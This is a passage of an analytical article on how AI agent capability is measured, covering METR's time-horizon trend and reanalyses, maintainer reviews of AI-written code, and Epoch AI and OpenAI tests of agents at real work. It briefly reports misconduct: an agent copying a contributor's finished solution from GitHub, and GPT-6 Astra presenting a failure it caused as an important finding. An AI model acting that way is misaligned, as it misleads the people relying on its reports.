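| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | By May 2026 | At least 16 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | |

These figures come from three task suites. GPT-2's two-second time horizon, quoted in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), comes from the original suite of 170 tasks, because METR did not retest models from before 2023 on the 228-task suite of January 2026. The rows from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview use that larger suite. GPT-6 Astra's figure comes from a suite that METR introduced in November.

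The same model can have several published horizons. METR put o3 at 94 minutes on the original suite and 121 minutes in January, and Kwa and colleagues give about 110. Changing the software that runs the tests can also change the result. On identical tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes in METR's old system to 164 in the new one, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR found a statistically significant difference in average scores for o3 but not for Sonnet, so Sonnet's larger change may be noise.

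METR also skips some releases, and says its chart is not a complete list of the most capable models. Its page has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon.

The time horizon for Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a headline figure that changed after publication. METR first reported 14.5 hours on 20 February 2026. On 3 March it corrected the penalty that had made its curves too shallow, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction had a smaller effect on earlier models.

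The strongest models were affected most because of where their curves cross 50 percent. GPT-4's crossing point has plenty of tasks on either side, so changing the curve's slope hardly moves it. Opus 4.6 passed most of the suite, so its crossing point is among the few longest tasks, where a shallower curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. The largest cut to any recent model's time horizon was 20 percent, equivalent to only five or six weeks of progress at the recent pace of growth.

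### Seven months or four?

If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises in a straight line. METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date, fits a line, and converts the slope into a doubling time. METR's January update gives these results:

| Models included | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
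| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure in the first row of the last column uses the original suite's estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. With a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year, and with 89 days it grows 17-fold, so any forecast that extends the line depends heavily on the starting date chosen.

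The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2023 it is a fifth shorter on the new suite, although the two calculations cover mostly the same models. The time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes on the new suite, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. Those two models alone would give a doubling time of about 188 days on the old suite and 148 on the new one. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it enlarged the suite without a rigid rule for selecting tasks.

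Growth has sped up on both suites, though, so the new tasks can't have caused the acceleration. Its size is less certain, because the figures since 2024 cover only about two years and METR gives no uncertainty intervals for them. The figures also predate the March correction, which probably lengthened the recent doubling times slightly by lowering the newest models' time horizons the most.

The acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration in three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, because computers can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools. But it had only about a year of data from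 before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering), so it could have missed a change.

### The ceiling at 16 hours

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The suite had too few tasks that such a model would fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and the longest took about 30 hours.

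A rough calculation shows the difficulty. If each of the 31 long tasks took 12 hours, and an agent's 80 percent horizon were a fifth of its 50 percent horizon, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 17 of the 31 and one with a 32-hour horizon about 22. Doubling the horizon, which takes months of progress, therefore adds only four or five completed tasks. Chance in which tasks METR included could easily shift either total by three. Shorter tasks don't help much in telling the two agents apart, since they would complete 92 and 95 percent of one-hour tasks.

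The intervals in the record reflect this. In January, the extra long tasks lowered the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but the upper bound for Opus 4.6 was more than five times its estimate. The Opus 4.6 interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a 12-fold range. That is more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at four months per doubling.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. She cited the shortage of long tasks and the fact that METR more often has to guess how long they take people. METR had human timings for six of the 14 longest tasks in its original suite, but for only five of the 31 longest in the January suite. Each attempt at a long task can take a skilled person a day or more, and many attempts fail, so adding tasks is much easier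 than timing them.

The January suite could establish little more about Mythos Preview's time horizon than that it was "at least 16 hours". That was enough to rule out a stall in progress, but too imprecise to show how much better the model was than Opus 4.6.

### The November 2026 update

METR replaced the chart on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. The new suite, TH2, contains tasks that would take people far longer than any in the January suite, and more open-ended ones.

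The news outlet The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, presumably at METR's usual 50 percent success rate (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year.

That pace agrees reasonably well with the older measurements. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of a little over five hours in November 2025, about ten months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If the horizon had then doubled every 196 days, the best models would have reached about 16 hours by September. Doubling every 131 days would have brought them to 27 hours, and every 3.6 months to about 37 hours, close to a work week. The comparison is rough because it combines two suites and starts from a figure with a wide interval, but it shows no sign that growth slowed in 2026.

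The new suite can measure longer time horizons, but METR set the difficulty of its tasks mostly by estimating how long they would take people, rather than by timing people doing them. METR's earlier estimates were usually within a factor of four of a task's true length. If errors of that size are random, they largely average out, and the typical error in the average length of 31 tasks would be about 20 percent. They don't average out if the estimators share a bias, such as expecting long projects to go more smoothly than they do. Measuring such a bias on week-long tasks would require timing people on many of them.

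### Tasks that need judgment

METR also included tasks that a program can't grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and METR staff scored the designs. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models got somewhat better at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". This seems slightly inconsistent with the finding that no design was useful, but perhaps a design can barely reach an acceptable standard and still not be one METR would choose to run.

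The task matters more than its size suggests because designing evaluations is a large part of METR's own job. The designer has to decide what is worth measuring, anticipate how an agent might score well without doing the work, and notice when a result would be uninformative. In most of METR's other tasks, someone else has already made those decisions and written a program to check the result.

METR began using such tests before the November update. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks over ten business days to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. One task was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. Another used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had already rated, which may be the source of the result on philosophical arguments.

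The judgment tasks are too few to support a trend line, and their grades depend on the opinions of a few raters. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work. The same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on work its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks.

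A model can have a time horizon of a work week and still fail to design one useful evaluation. The horizon is measured on long tasks with checkable results, whereas much of the work in designing an evaluation is recognising a good one. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore not a sound basis for predicting when models will be good at tasks that depend on this kind of judgment.

### Are longer tasks always harder for AI?

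The time horizon measures ability only if longer tasks are harder for AI. METR's formula also treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data.

They started from a version of METR's formula in which all models have the same slope, and replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve:

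log(p / (1 − p)) = a − β × f(log t)

Here *p*, *t* and *β* have the same meanings as in METR's formula, and *a* is the model's ability. The curve *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it can never fall as human time increases.

METR's assumption is the special case in which f is a straight line. METR had also tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each model, but these curves predicted no better than straight lines. A single shared curve uses the results of all 26 models, so it is less likely to be distorted by one model's chance results.

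Nguyen and Fithian also built a second, more detailed version that gives each task its own difficulty. This is the value of f for the task's human time, plus one adjustment for its family and another for the task itself. A computer alternates between estimating the difficulties and refitting the curve until the two agree. This version also gives less weight to repeated runs of one model on one task, because they usually have the same result and so add little information.

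To check that the extra flexibility was worthwhile, they split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each version on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. Both versions were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures.

The fitted curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A slight increase in ability moves a model's horizon most of the way across that range, so models with true horizons of 4 and 15 minutes may be very similar in ability. The correction mainly affects six models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new estimates fall outside METR's 95 percent intervals. For the strongest models, the straight and flexible curves almost coincide, so the reanalysis gives no reason to revise the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6.

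It doesn't undermine the growth trend either. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the trend, and one of their results supports it. When they put their estimates of the models' abilities on the same scale as METR's published horizons, the two were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996 (where 1 is a perfect match). Their own corrected horizons matched the ability estimates less closely. METR's straight line seems to have smoothed over the flat stretch and produced something close to a pure ability score. The rise on the chart is therefore good evidence that ability grew steadily, even though the horizons in minutes are wrong for some of the older models.

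The flat stretch is more worrying because it could recur among longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian had tasks of up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the relationship between task length and difficulty should stay straight beyond that. If difficulty hardly rose between 30 and 100 hours, a small improvement in models could more than triple the horizon, but if it rose steeply, steady improvement would look like a stall. A work week is beyond the range of their data, so working out what another doubling means at that length would require a similar analysis of METR's new suite.

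### Why the slope is firmer than the level

ErnestScribbler examined another assumption, that METR knows exactly how long each task takes a person. The reanalysis, posted on 29 November 2026 with its code, carried the uncertainty from small samples, failed attempts and missing timings through to the horizons and the doubling time. (AI wrote practically all of the code, as the post discloses.)

Counting failed attempts can noticeably raise the estimate of how long a task takes. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours, another in three, and a third gives up after six. The geometric mean of the two successes is about 2.4 hours. If the third person would have needed at least six hours, the mean for all three is at least 3.3 hours, or 35 percent more. ErnestScribbler's adjustment added a similar amount, 28 to 47 percent, to the models' horizons. The right adjustment is hard to know, because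 many failures had little to do with a task's difficulty.

A larger error is possible if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow as a group. If the group were unrepresentative by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The horizon for Opus 4.6 could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. The reason is visible in the equation for steady growth. If h is the best models' horizon, D is the date and T is the doubling time, then

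log₂ h = a + D / T

where a sets the level of the line. If all of METR's human times are too long by a factor c, every horizon is too long by the same factor. This adds log₂ c to a and leaves T as it was. The line on the chart moves up or down, but its slope stays the same.

Rapid growth also makes errors in the estimated time horizon less important for some purposes, such as forecasting when models will reach a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it shifts the forecast by a little over four months. The same error matters more to somebody deciding whether to delegate a particular job today, because the job could be well inside or well outside the model's range, depending on the true horizon.

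An error changes the slope only if it varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by assigning stronger people to harder tasks, though this can't be tested with the public data. If so, the times for hard tasks would be too short relative to those for easy ones, recent models' horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. METR could check this by comparing how the same people did on different tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked it for the data.

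The switch from timing people to estimating task lengths could have a similar effect, in either direction. Suppose the best models' horizon appears to grow from 5 to 40 hours in ten months, which is three doublings, or one every 3.3 months. If the 40-hour tasks would actually take people 20 hours, and the 5-hour figure is right, there were only two doublings, or one every five months. Over the whole record since 2019, the same twofold error would only reduce the count from 16 doublings to 15. The long-run doubling time is therefore the most reliable of METR's figures. The recent one is more useful to forecasters, but it depends much more on whether METR has the lengths of its longest tasks right.

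### Extending the line

METR fits an exponential trend partly because it matched the early data, on models released between 2019 and March 2025, much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which speeds up until it becomes infinite at a certain date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and later levels off. It has seen no levelling off, and without one, tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the level at which the curve will flatten.

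METR calculates each AI model's time horizon and then fits a line through the horizons. Using the January data, Moss instead fitted everything together in one statistical model and tried four shapes for the growth curve. All four predicted the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly, so METR's results alone can't determine which shape to use.

According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study from November found that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. If this effect is real and growing, doubling times should keep shrinking.

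Cotra's forecast shows how much a change in the growth rate can matter within a year. On 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record, she wrote that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that the horizon would be below about 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the following month, and in March she called her forecasts for software much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a work week is at the top of her range months before the end of the year, though it was measured on a different suite from the one she had in mind.

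A work month is about four work weeks, so two more doublings would take the horizon from a week to a month. Counting from September 2026, that would take about seven months at the recent pace, or about 13 at the slower pace of 2019 to 2025. Either way, the horizon would reach a month in 2027, the first year of the 2027 to 2031 range that *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* gives for month-long tasks. If METR's estimates for week-long tasks are double what they should be, the horizon would need one more doubling, which would add between four and seven months.

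## Is code that passes the tests finished work?

Code that passes its tests often isn't finished. Tests check what a program does, but a project's maintainers also have to understand the code and keep it working for years. In one review of AI-written code that had passed its tests, reviewers rejected about half of it, and in another they rejected all of it. Both reviews covered models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models do better work, but in November 2026 the best still fell short of what one research group expects from its own staff.

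### Fifteen submissions, none of them mergeable

In August 2025, METR tested an agent on 18 issues from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000. The projects' contributors had already resolved these issues, taking between 20 minutes and four hours on each and 1.3 hours on average. METR chose issues for which the contributors had written tests, so that it could grade the agent's attempts automatically as well as by hand.

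The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold. It had a working copy of the project but not the contributors' tests. Its instructions were to resolve the issue, check that the solution worked, run any style checks the project had, and submit a pull request. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the contributor's finished solution on GitHub.

The agent passed the tests in 38 percent of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points in each direction. METR then picked one run per issue at random and reviewed 15 of the 18. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. To count as mergeable, a submission had to be free of five kinds of fault:

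| Fault | Found in the 11 submissions that failed the tests | Found in the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting, style or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

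None of the 15 submissions was mergeable as it stood. Every one had at least three of the five faults, and three had all five. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Even 26 minutes is about a third of the time the contributors had spent on the whole job. Both estimates are rough guesses by people who had not written the original fixes.

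One of the four submissions that passed was a function for cutting a piece out of a string. It must treat an emoji built from several characters as a single unit. The agent's version did the same job as the contributor's and passed all 26 tests. But it counted the units with its own code instead of calling a function the library already had, much like the repair to Requests, and it added unnecessary checks. It also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR thought these problems would take 15 minutes to fix.

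Apart from errors in the main function, the faults were about as common in submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed. The tests checked the main function well enough, but in this small sample they gave almost no information about the rest of the work.

The result of none out of 15 is less bad than it sounds. An agent that produced mergeable work 18 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of producing none in 15 attempts. Both projects are large and have unusually strict standards, and missing documentation would matter much less in a small company's internal tool. METR also spent only a few hours on the agent's instructions, and suggests that better ones, with good examples from each project, might close part of the gap.

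### What maintainers turned down

METR staff did the reviewing in 2025. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI submissions, which covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The submissions came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

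The maintainers worked on GitHub and decided whether to accept each submission or request changes, as they would for a real contribution. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written it. They could not run the automatic checks that projects normally use, but they knew the code had passed a set of tests. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. That favoured the agents, since missing tests had been a fault in nearly every submission in 2025.

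METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. Some rejections of AI code must therefore reflect one reviewer's taste, or standards that had changed since the fix. METR allowed for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68 percent, so an agent with a 34 percent acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

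After this adjustment, the agents scored on average 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests, and the maintainers would not have merged about half of the submissions that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjustment is uncertain because maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes, which are now part of their projects. If that made them more lenient towards those fixes, the true baseline is below 68 percent and the agents' adjusted scores should be somewhat higher.

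The objections went beyond minor details. The maintainers also rated how close each submission was to being mergeable, and METR recalculated the scores, counting any submission at least 80 percent of the way there as a success. About 85 percent of the human fixes met this easier standard, but the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores.

For each rejection, the maintainers recorded the main reason. Some submissions had poor code quality, some broke other parts of the project, and some didn't fix the issue at all, which means the benchmark's tests had been too lenient. The mix changed from model to model:

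- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases in which code that passed did not properly fix the issue.
- Claude Opus 4 had hardly more submissions accepted than 3.7 Sonnet. Many of its attempts failed only on code quality, where the older model's had failed the tests.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly through better code quality.
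- GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

A test score would show little of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Opus 4, and it would hide GPT-5's weakness.

The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so their larger gaps could reflect a more demanding project or a more demanding reviewer.

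Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually receives comments and revises the work, so METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reported that about half of the solutions "would never get merged", but the evidence shows only that the maintainers would not have merged them as first submitted. Nobody tested how many would have become acceptable after a round of comments, or how much of the maintainers' time that would have taken.

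### A 50-minute horizon or an 8-minute one

METR also calculated two time horizons for each model, one from the test results and one from the maintainers' decisions. It used SWE-bench Verified's estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer.

| Model | 50 percent horizon by tests | 50 percent horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
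| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These figures are less stable than METR's usual horizons because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length. METR also appears to have used the maintainers' unadjusted decisions. If so, the table exaggerates the difference, since the maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the human fixes. The horizon is clearly much shorter by the maintainers' standard, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

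For Sonnet 4.5, the ratio is about six, or a little over two and a half doublings. If the horizon for mergeable code grows as fast as METR's main measure, it would be 10 months behind at the recent doubling time, or 18 months at the long-run one. METR's data aren't enough to tell whether it does. Adjusted acceptance rates rose by about 10 percentage points a year less than test scores, but the difference was only weakly significant. It shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release. For scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

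### Do messier tasks change the picture?

Benchmarks leave out other parts of real work besides review by a maintainer. Kwa and colleagues listed some of these when they introduced the time horizon in 2025. Their tasks are graded automatically and involve nobody else. The tasks rarely require the agent to conserve a limited resource, one mistake seldom ruins the result, and the environment usually changes only when the agent changes it.

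Kwa and colleagues turned differences like these into 16 features and counted how many applied to each task that takes a person a minute or more. The count is the task's *messiness*. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of similar length, but their success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks.

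In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR should have emphasized results on the messier half of its tasks. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30 percent of those tasks. Witkin considers this result more realistic because METR itself uses messiness to describe how its tasks differ from hard real-world ones. He adds that a chart of it would never have had the same impact as METR's graph.

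METR gave no comment for Witkin's article. Witkin says he has often heard the reply that the chart's trend matters more than its level, and Kwa and colleagues had made a similar point in their paper. Their data on messiness support this reply, since a chart of the messier half of the tasks would also have shown fast progress, from a lower starting point.

The reply doesn't help someone judge whether an agent can do a messy job today, because that depends on the agent's current level of performance. It also rests on tasks that were only slightly messy. Similar growth on tasks with messiness scores of 2 and 5 doesn't guarantee similar growth on a research paper, and in November 2026 models did poorly on the judgment tasks that METR had added to its tests.

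Witkin's other answer is that METR's errors may differ from task to task, in which case they would distort the trend too. He gives two examples:

- He identified 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks in the 2025 suite. Eleven of them had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. Models may have memorised some of the answers, which would inflate their scores on those tasks and not on others.
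- Few of the people METR timed were specialists in the task they attempted. Specialists might shorten the long tasks much more than the short ones. The horizons of recent models would then be too long, and the true doubling time would be longer than METR's.

Both are good reasons to distrust an exact doubling time, but much weaker reasons to doubt that growth was fast. Specialists would have to be thousands of times quicker on the long tasks, but not on the short ones, to explain away a rise from two seconds to 12 hours. Witkin also objected that METR never calculated the uncertainty in its human times, which he expected to be enormous, but ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that this uncertainty hardly affects the doubling time. Witkin's conclusion that the graph "cannot be saved" is therefore too strong, though his complaint about what its vertical axis means is well founded.

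### Whose two hours?

The best evidence for that complaint is the comparison on METR's own code, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The contractor's time is probably the better guide to how hard a task is for an agent, which also starts without any memory of the project, but the work saved depends on how long the maintainer would have taken. An agent that completes a "two-hour task" may have saved an experienced maintainer less than half an hour. If the result then needs 26 minutes of repairs, like the passing submissions in METR's 2025 review, the saving could disappear.

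The 2025 review also allows a rough check of how widely the 5- to 18-fold gap applies. Its issues took experienced contributors 1.3 hours on average. If contractors would have needed 5 to 18 times as long, the issues would count as 6.5- to 23-hour tasks on METR's usual scale. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about one hour, METR's formula with a typical slope of 0.8 predicts a pass rate of only 7 to 18 percent on tasks that long. The model passed 38 percent of the issues, close to the 45 percent that the formula predicts for 1.3-hour tasks.

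So these issues were about as hard for the agent as METR tasks with the same stated length. (METR says in a footnote that issues timed with experienced contributors should be easier than its usual tasks. This looks like a slip, since newcomers would need longer than those contributors did.) Perhaps the contractors' disadvantage would have been smaller here, because the two projects are well documented and the issues clearly described. Or perhaps an agent is held back less by being new to a project, because it can read code far faster than a person. Either way, the ratio from METR's internal project can't be used as a general conversion rate.

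### Models at work for Epoch AI

Benchmarks built from old pull requests cover only code. Epoch AI has also tested models on work that its own staff do, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. As Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, the October 2026 round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each of six models received its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new hire would get, and one attempt per task with no human help.

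*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Fable put too much information into a graphic it had to design, even though it could consult many examples of Epoch AI's style. In a pilot experiment, Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

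Hong and colleagues say that a person who submitted any of this work would have had it rejected or sent back for revision, so a score of 65 percent here does not mean that the models succeeded 65 percent of the time. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model's chance of meeting each one doesn't depend on the others. A model that meets 65 percent of requirements would complete the whole task about 1 percent of the time. At 82 percent, it would complete the task about 14 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, about 60 percent of the time. Real faults tend to occur together, so the true figures would be less extreme, but the share of finished work can still stay near zero while scores improve, then rise quickly once scores are high.

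Epoch AI published another round, with newer models, on 17 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model checking its own submission may miss faults that a human reviewer would catch.

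If the two rounds were equally strict, Anthropic's best model cut its shortfall from 35 points to 18 with one new release, while OpenAI's best made no progress. The number of finished tasks was zero in both rounds, but that count excludes a basic charting task that Epoch AI had dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. In February, an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand over his own job to AI for Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, and it failed every task.

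Results are similar on the Remote Labor Index, a larger test of whole projects drawn from paid freelance work, including architecture, video, data analysis and web applications. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a result counts as a success only if human evaluators judge it at least as good as a professional's. The best success rate was 2.5 percent in October 2025. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 464* that by July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3 percent and Claude Fable 5 16.1 percent. The best rate rose about sixfold in nine months, but the best model still failed about five projects in six.

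The most relevant recent scores for code come from FrontierCode, which grades whether a change is mergeable. In June 2026, Fable 5 scored 51 points lower on FrontierCode than on SWE-Bench Pro, a wider gap than METR had found between test results and maintainers' decisions. GPT-6 Astra's score in September was more than twice Fable 5's, but the two scores may not cover the same tasks, so better models may not account for all of the increase. FrontierCode's current version also relies partly on a model's judgment for grading, and even the maintainers in METR's review disagreed with their own projects' past decisions on a third of the human-written fixes.

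## How often do agents succeed at work people actually delegate?

Epoch AI and the Remote Labor Index test agents on realistic work, but the evaluators choose the tasks. OpenAI has measured how often coding agents succeed at jobs that its own researchers gave them in the course of their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared on 6 September, and a second report with the same main title followed on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November estimates of how often agents finished a job without human intervention:

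| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates rose quickly but are far below what METR's results would suggest. For a model with a time horizon of a work week, METR's formula with a typical slope of 0.8 predicts success on about 89 percent of the shorter jobs and 83 percent of the longer ones.

### How OpenAI judged success

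The September report describes how OpenAI first measured success, using data from January to July. An "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts cases into categories, judged whether the agents had succeeded at what OpenAI's researchers asked for. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need.

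OpenAI does not say in that report how it sampled the tasks, who or what estimated the human times, or how often the classifier agreed with the researchers who had requested the work. The classifier's accuracy matters because models can judge this kind of work poorly, as Epoch AI's November test showed.

The September figures leave out tasks whose outcome OpenAI could not determine. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain. The reported success rate would be 50 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60. If researchers tend to drop hopeless sessions without recording why, many of the uncertain cases will be failures and the reported rate will be too high. OpenAI also left points off its chart if they came from fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

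An *intervention* is when a person steps in to steer the agent. The September report doesn't define the term more precisely, so answering an agent's question may or may not count. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. If that was also true in March, the 13 percent of tasks that agents completed unaided were less than half of all successes, so more than 26 percent of the tasks succeeded with or without help.

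Which of these rates matters depends on how closely someone is willing to watch the work. A person working with one agent can correct it along the way and may care only about the final result, but correcting several agents at once is harder. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at their daily peak, on average.

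OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so the March and October figures can't simply be added to the end of September's chart.

In September, OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were finishing about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. The two statements are compatible because the intern gets human help, and because completing some tasks of a given length is a much lower standard than completing most of them.

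### From 79 percent to 25

Success rates varied more by kind of work than by task length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The gap was 54 points, compared with 11 points between the two length bands in October. Task length may explain part of the 54-point gap if checking on a training run is usually a shorter job than writing serving code.

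The 25 percent figure counts only unaided successes, so the other 75 percent can include code that worked after a researcher stepped in. The summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, nevertheless states that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks".

Another OpenAI project shows how much the success rate depends on where the job is supposed to end. The company uses Codex agents to investigate changes that slow ChatGPT down. Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) combines figures from OpenAI's engineering post of 19 November with others that the company's performance team gave to VentureBeat:

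| Stage | Number | Share of investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations in just over three months | More than 1,700 | 100% |
| Root cause found | More than 600 | About 35% |
| Fix proposed | About 400 | About 24% |
| Fix shipped exactly as the agent wrote it | About 15 | About 1% |

The agents found the cause of a slowdown about a third of the time, which gave a team that only wanted diagnoses more than 600 of them. They almost never wrote the code that shipped, though about 50 of the shipped fixes matched their suggestions or drew on them. Neither rate is a clean measure of ability, because some investigations may have been false alarms with no cause to find, and engineers may have had good reasons to solve a problem another way or leave it alone.

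### People choose what to delegate

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, but at work people choose which jobs to delegate, and their choices change as they learn what agents can do. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI itself warned about this in November. The rise from 23 to 46 percent could come from better agents, better choices about what to delegate, or both.

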